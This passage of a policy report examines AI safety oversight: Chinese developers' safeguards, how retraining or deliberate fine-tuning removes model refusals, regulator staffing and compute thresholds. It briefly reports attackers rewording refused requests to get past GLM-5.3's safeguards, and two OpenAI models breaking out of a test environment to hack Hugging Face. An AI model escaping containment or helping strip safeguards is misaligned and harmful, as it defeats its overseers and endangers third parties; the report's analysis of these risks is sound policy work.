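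These findings are hard to reconcile with Z.ai's C- for current harms, the same grade as Alibaba's. One reason is that the institute stopped collecting evidence before GLM-5.3 came out. Another is that the index relied on general safety benchmarks, while Fasano and colleagues looked at determined attackers, who may get help by rewording a crude request that the model refused.

Similarly, British and American government testers reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Their findings appear in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST.

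Most of that assessment measures ability. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do, so these figures don't show which developer protects its model better.

CAISI has compared security more directly. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and DeepSeek's did worse on security, performance and cost, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the comparison wasn't simply between open and closed models. It was still between a Chinese developer and richer American ones. CAISI also has a political mandate. According to NIST, the President's AI plan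 directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". This affects which developers and faults it examines, but is no reason to reject its measurements.

Chinese models also tend to be less capable, and a weaker model needs less protection. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly smaller gap in cyber abilities between the best open-weight and closed models.

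One way around this problem is to compare what developers did when their models reached the same level. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, Anthropic limited it to trusted defenders. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached a similar level five months later, and Z.ai let anyone download it, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that the release was staged. Money may partly explain the difference. Anthropic had other models to sell while it held one back, whereas a start-up may depend on each release to impress customers and investors. But Z.ai may also have viewed open release differently, and defenders had had five months to prepare by then.

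It is unclear how much open release itself weakens safety. Concordia AI's 2025 tests found open-weight and closed models about equally safe overall, though open-weight models did notably worse in biology. A year later, open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as agents, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). The two organizations tested different models for different faults, so the contrast doesn't prove that open-weight models got worse. The leading closed models may instead have improved faster.

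Comparing open-weight developers only with one another would remove this complication, but it could hide part of the effect of being short of money. If Kotasthane and colleagues are right that developers give models away to survive, a lack of money leads some of them to give up control over how people use their models, and this comparison would miss that. However, Alibaba and Nvidia also publish weights, and neither does it to survive.

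Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they choose to. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving, but safety against loss of control had stalled. By October it had reported new curbs on cyber offense in Kimi, the Moonshot product that failed the government testers' check in July, and a new safety department at ByteDance. Moonshot is a start-up, while ByteDance is among the richest technology companies in China.

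### Safeguards that survive or disappear in retraining

The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a downloaded model still carries the original developer's training after someone has renamed it and put it in another product. If an open-weight model was trained to refuse requests for help with poisons, a start-up that retrains it inherits that refusal. A poor developer can therefore have a fairly safe model without having done any safety work, and a regulator may learn more from the name of the original model than from the developer's budget.

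It inherits faults in the same way. Someone who builds on GLM-5.3 begins with safeguards that Fasano and colleagues could usually get past.

A downloaded model includes only some of the protections that large developers use. They also have safeguards outside the model's parameters, such as filters that check its answers and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Each firm that runs its own copy has to supply these itself. A shortage of money could matter most here, because the costs continue for as long as the model is in use. The published tests mostly cover the original developers' models, so they provide little evidence of how many small firms replace these safeguards.

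The model's trained refusals may not last either, because retraining changes the parameters that produce them. A firm that trains a model on thousands of helpful answers to engineering questions, with no refusals among them, could make it more willing to answer any request, including harmful ones. The firm might not notice the change, because its customers would be asking about engineering.

People can also remove safeguards on purpose. According to the House committee, removing them from Z.ai's model takes a few thousand dollars of compute. At $4,000, that would be about 2% of a $200,000 voucher, so a criminal group hardly needs a subsidy to do it. Subsidies seem more likely to add developers that remove safeguards by accident. Those firms don't want to cause harm and might well fix the problem if a cheap test revealed it. Testing the model on the same few hundred prompts before and after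 retraining would catch at least the obvious losses.

The original developer can prepare for this too. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it in 2025. The team trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web for them. They also trained it on hacking exercises. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk.

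In its experiment, OpenAI assumed that safeguards would fail and tested how much harm the model could do without them. Few small developers could afford to hire the specialists for such a study. They may not need to, because one careful study of a base model covers much of what its derivatives could do. That reassurance is limited, since later retraining methods might make the same model more capable, and OpenAI studied only two kinds of danger.

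A dangerous product may require no retraining. In September and October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House committee describe a free Chinese hacking tool, meant for testing a network's defenses, that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool's maker did not have to be a model developer, so a list of subsidized developers might not have included them.

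### The developers nobody has rated

Raters concentrate on the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute chose its companies mainly from a public leaderboard, then made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Evaluating even the most capable models is becoming more work, as NIST found more Chinese companies reaching the country's frontier when it tested an earlier Kimi model in 2025.

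The results described here name only six Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Nobody knows how many developers made the 1,245 generative AI services on China's register, but even if there were only 300, these six would be 2% of them. None of the six resembles a small firm that uses a city voucher to help retrain a model.

This limits what anyone can infer from the weak link between wealth and safety scores. Money might matter a lot up to some point and very little beyond it. Suppose a decent safety program costs $2 million a year. Z.ai, one of the poorer companies in the ratings, could pay for it with less than 1% of what it spent on research compute in a year. A start-up with a yearly budget of $1 million could not afford it. A study of Z.ai, Alibaba and Google would find no effect of wealth on safety, since all three can afford the program, but that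 finding would not hold for the start-up.

Another problem is that raters select the most capable companies. A developer with little money qualifies only if it is unusually good at something, and the same talent or management could make its safety work unusually good too. Ordinary poor developers never appear in the ratings. Rated companies also know that journalists and customers will see their grades, so they have more reason to worry about their reputations than firms that no one tests.

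There are also reasons to expect unrated developers to do better. Many have weak models, and some started from a model with good refusals and barely changed it. Small firms that serve hospitals or banks may have demanding customers. So we can't infer from the rated companies' scores whether the rest do better or worse.

Researchers could test a random sample of 60 services from China's register with the same dangerous and harmless prompts, and record who funded each developer and which model it started from. This would show what share of services pass, to within about 13 percentage points. If none of the 60 failed, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all services on the register would fail. Testing each retrained model alongside its original would show how often retraining removes safeguards.

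Judging the effect of subsidies would take a larger sample. If half of unsubsidized developers passed and 30% of subsidized ones did, researchers would need about 93 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to match the groups by age, since subsidized firms may be newer.

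## What AI regulators' staffing and caseloads show

AI regulators in Europe and the United States probably have too few specialists to examine every new model from the dozen or so leading developers. They would be short of staff even if cities issued no compute vouchers. Small subsidized developers can add to the shortage only where the law requires someone to check them. China's filing system requires such checks, but the new American state laws mostly don't.

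### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit in late July. The New York Times still found only about 40 in September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

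The safety unit and a second unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). That would bring the two units to about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The units would still be about 50 short of that, or more if some of their staff work on other parts of the Act.

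Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to make developers hand over documents and give it access to their models, including source code. It can also order a developer to fix a problem or, in the worst cases, withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For any developer with less than 500 million euros in turnover, that maximum is 15 million euros, which many start-ups could not pay. Developers that withhold information or access can be fined 1% or 7.5 million euros.

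So far the AI Office has mainly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

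The Commission has not said how many developers the office supervises. The count of more than 180 organizations that have signed a code of practice on transparency does not show how many model developers there are, because that code is about labeling AI-generated content.

More staff would not solve all of the office's problems. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes, so even an office with 400 specialists might have had no clear right to intervene.

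### How China files a service

China's system covers far more developers than the leading few, and it can do so partly because developers carry out much of the testing themselves. A generative AI service for the public goes through five steps:

1. The developer tests the service, or hires another company to test it, against a set of technical requirements.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The application includes the test results, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, and an account that officials can use to try the service.
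3. Provincial officials check the documents, try the service, and send the application to the national office.
4. The national office reviews it and publishes the names of approved services.
5. After release, the developer must display its filing number, take complaints and deal with illegal output. Officials can inspect the service and ask about its training data and algorithms.

An application provider that only calls a model already on file registers with the provincial office and skips the national review.

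China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), which a similar national standard replaced in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, people must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

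The list consists mostly of risks such as banned political content, insults to ethnic groups and leaked trade secrets. A pass mark of 90% would be far too low for more serious dangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

The regulator added 133 services in September and October 2026, or about 67 a month. If each took the usual two to five months, officials had roughly 130 to 330 applications under review at any time, not counting applications that failed. Five regions have over 80% of the models. If they also receive 80% of the applications, each of their provincial offices would handle about 11 new ones a month, while the other 26 offices would average one every two months. The heaviest caseloads are therefore in regions where many cities pay developers to file.

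Checks after release are weaker. The separate register of algorithms was supposed to track updates to models, but according to Qian, only a few developers refiled their models in 2022 and 2023. A developer could therefore file a modest model and later replace it with a much more capable one without a new review.

Officials also run campaigns against products already in use. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking apps, mini-programs and AI agents in the first stage of one campaign. That is nearly five times the number of services on its register at the end of 2025. Most of these products were probably built on other companies' models, but filing still appears to miss a lot.

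### Testers without legal powers

The American testing center that evaluated DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports.

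The White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The move could bring the center more money and attention, but critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

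*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), describes a framework that lets companies submit advanced models to the center for testing up to 30 days before release. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the center's caseload might be.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no additional legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release but relies on developers' goodwill for access. Goodwill may be enough when a company wants free expert testing and a good reputation. A start-up in a hurry has less reason to volunteer, and the institute has little reason to ask.

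### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of checks on the most capable models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team verifies that this monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

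If companies did all this well, a regulator could check the auditors' work instead of repeating it. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start". ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

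A new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, is responsible for implementing the accord (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Six signatories could probably run such a body easily, but they might write standards that suit themselves, and small developers would have no seat on it.

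All six signatories are rich, so the accord does nothing about developers that are short of money. It also leaves out every Chinese developer.

### Developers per specialist

Nobody has published comparable figures for how many safety specialists each of these bodies has, but a rough comparison is possible. If the American and British bodies spend half their budgets on specialists who cost $250,000 a year each, the American center has 20 specialists and the British institute has 160. The AI Office has about 40. Suppose also that the world has 100 developers of general-purpose models, 12 of which make the most capable ones, and subsidies then add 50 small developers.

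| Body | Specialists | Developers per specialist, all 100 | After 50 small developers enter | Only the 12 most capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American center | 20 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| EU AI Office | 40 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| British institute | 160 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

If the AI Office had to monitor every developer, the newcomers would raise its caseload by half. If it monitored only the top 12, the newcomers would not add to its caseload, and it would have about three specialists for each of the 12.

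Three specialists per developer is still not many. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people two months, or one specialist-year, and each of the 12 developers releases four major models a year. That makes 48 evaluations a year. If the AI Office's specialists spent half their time on evaluations, they could do 20. So the office could not evaluate all of the leading developers' major models, even if it evaluated none from start-ups.

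China would need a much larger staff to work this closely. Its Cyberspace Administration has 1,245 services on its register and would need about 500 specialists to match the AI Office's ratio of 0.4 per developer, counting each service as one developer. The agency hasn't said how many people review filings, but its standard tests are much quicker than a two-month evaluation.

### Where the laws draw the line

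Western lawmakers have limited the caseload with thresholds, mostly based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is a rough guide to the model's capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

| Law | Training operations | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10^23 | Any | Keep technical documents, have a copyright policy, summarize training data |
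| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Any | Also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Also undergo a yearly independent audit, from 2028 |

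A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for around $2 an hour. At that price, reaching the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, its higher threshold of 10^25 costs $14 million, and California's threshold of 10^26 costs $140 million. A developer that received Shenzhen's largest voucher, for a contract worth about $2.8 million, could buy 2 × 10^24 operations. A model trained with that much computing would be well above the EU's lower threshold, but at only a fifth of its higher one and a fiftieth of California's. If the developer released the model under an open license, it would also be exempt from most of the EU's documentation duties.

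Firms that retrain someone else's model mostly fall outside the EU's rules altogether. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a firm generally becomes responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The American revenue thresholds exclude most start-ups from the full duties, even those that train from scratch. (California still asks smaller companies that pass 10^26 operations for some basic reports.)

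Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could carry out several simulated cyberattacks. But the company's 2025 revenue was $106 million, so on that year's figures California's revenue test would exempt it from having to produce a safety framework, however much computing it used. The test would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet. Revenue is a poor measure if lawmakers want to cover developers that are short of money but have dangerous models.

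### How a dangerous model could slip under

The case for watching only the top developers gets weaker as others find cheaper ways to reach the same abilities.

DeepSeek's V3 model was among the best in the world when it came out, yet it was trained with less computation than the EU's higher threshold. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the model.

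Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. After three and a half years, a developer with Shenzhen's largest voucher could afford it. The leading models would be even more dangerous by then, but the older ability would still be dangerous too. A threshold in dollars has the same weakness. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US, which The Next Web describes, would require developers to be able to shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train. As training got cheaper, a model of the same ability would fall below that threshold.

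The gap between closed and open-weight models may already be shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But regulators already know the companies that made these models, Z.ai and DeepSeek, well. A regulator could respond by adding a handful of names to the list of developers it oversees.

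Copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a more capable one, is harder to track. DeepSeek trained several small models this way on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If each example had 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained that model on them twice, the retraining took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. At the prices above, that would cost around $2,000, plus the cost of producing the examples.

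A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The computing for DeepSeek's small model cost less than $2,500, so it would have fallen far below that threshold. A much lower threshold would have covered thousands of hobbyists and students.

Derivatives of open-weight models are even more numerous. Lin reports "hundreds of thousands" of them. If the AI Office's 40 safety specialists had to check 200,000, at the low end of that range, each would have 5,000. But many derivatives are just compressed copies, and software can do the first check. An automatic test that ran for two and a half hours on a rented chip would cost $5, or $1 million for all 200,000. If it flagged 1% of them, each specialist would have 50 to investigate. That is a lot of work, though possible over a year, and the office could start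 with the most downloaded ones.

Compute thresholds work well for deciding which developers should get a two-month evaluation, but falling below a threshold is weak evidence that a developer's models are safe. A cheap test of many small models would cover some of that gap without requiring each start-up to do the paperwork of a large company, though it would still miss unpublished models.

### Shared tests and the Illinois audits

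Small developers could do more safety work if they shared tests. Suppose a good test for biological dangers costs $2 million to create and $10,000 to run on one model. If 100 developers each made their own, they would spend $201 million in total. If they shared one, they would spend $3 million, or $30,000 each. A city could deduct that $30,000 from a $280,000 voucher and leave the developer with almost 90% of its subsidy.

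Some shared tests exist. Britain's institute has released evaluation tools that nonprofits around the world now use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in partnership with the American center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the American standards agency NIST also launched a platform in July that grades models using exclusive data. This is sensible, since a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. But the platform measures performance, and its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). It would need to test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards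 to do much for safety oversight.

Regulators could share results as well as tests. Under the earlier assumptions, the American, European and British bodies have 220 specialists between them. If those specialists spent half their time on evaluations, they could do 110 a year, more than twice the 48 that the leading developers would need. Christoph notes that the EU, the US and the UK already belong to an international network that is working on common evaluation methods. Sharing results would be harder, because developers might refuse to let one government pass their secrets to another. The AI Office also couldn't rely on an American center that didn't share its findings. If all the regulators depended on the same test, they would also all miss any flaw it failed to detect.

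Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could give the state detailed information about each company without a large staff of its own.

The Illinois audits could, however, draw away specialists whom government testers need. If the law covers ten developers and each audit takes five people three months, the audits would require 12.5 specialist-years, equivalent to more than half of the American center's assumed staff. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, according to Christoph, and the accord's six signatories will also want outside auditors.

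The audits will also be much less useful if developers can choose lenient auditors, as factories in Gujarat did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators, which could weaken their incentive to be lenient. The body could also train new evaluators before 2028.

A yearly audit is slow by the standards of AI. If a developer released a model every three months, the oldest of the four models released between audits would have been in use for nine months by the time the auditors arrived. A small developer that retrains an open-weight model would never be audited, but it could still benefit if the auditors published tests it could run itself.
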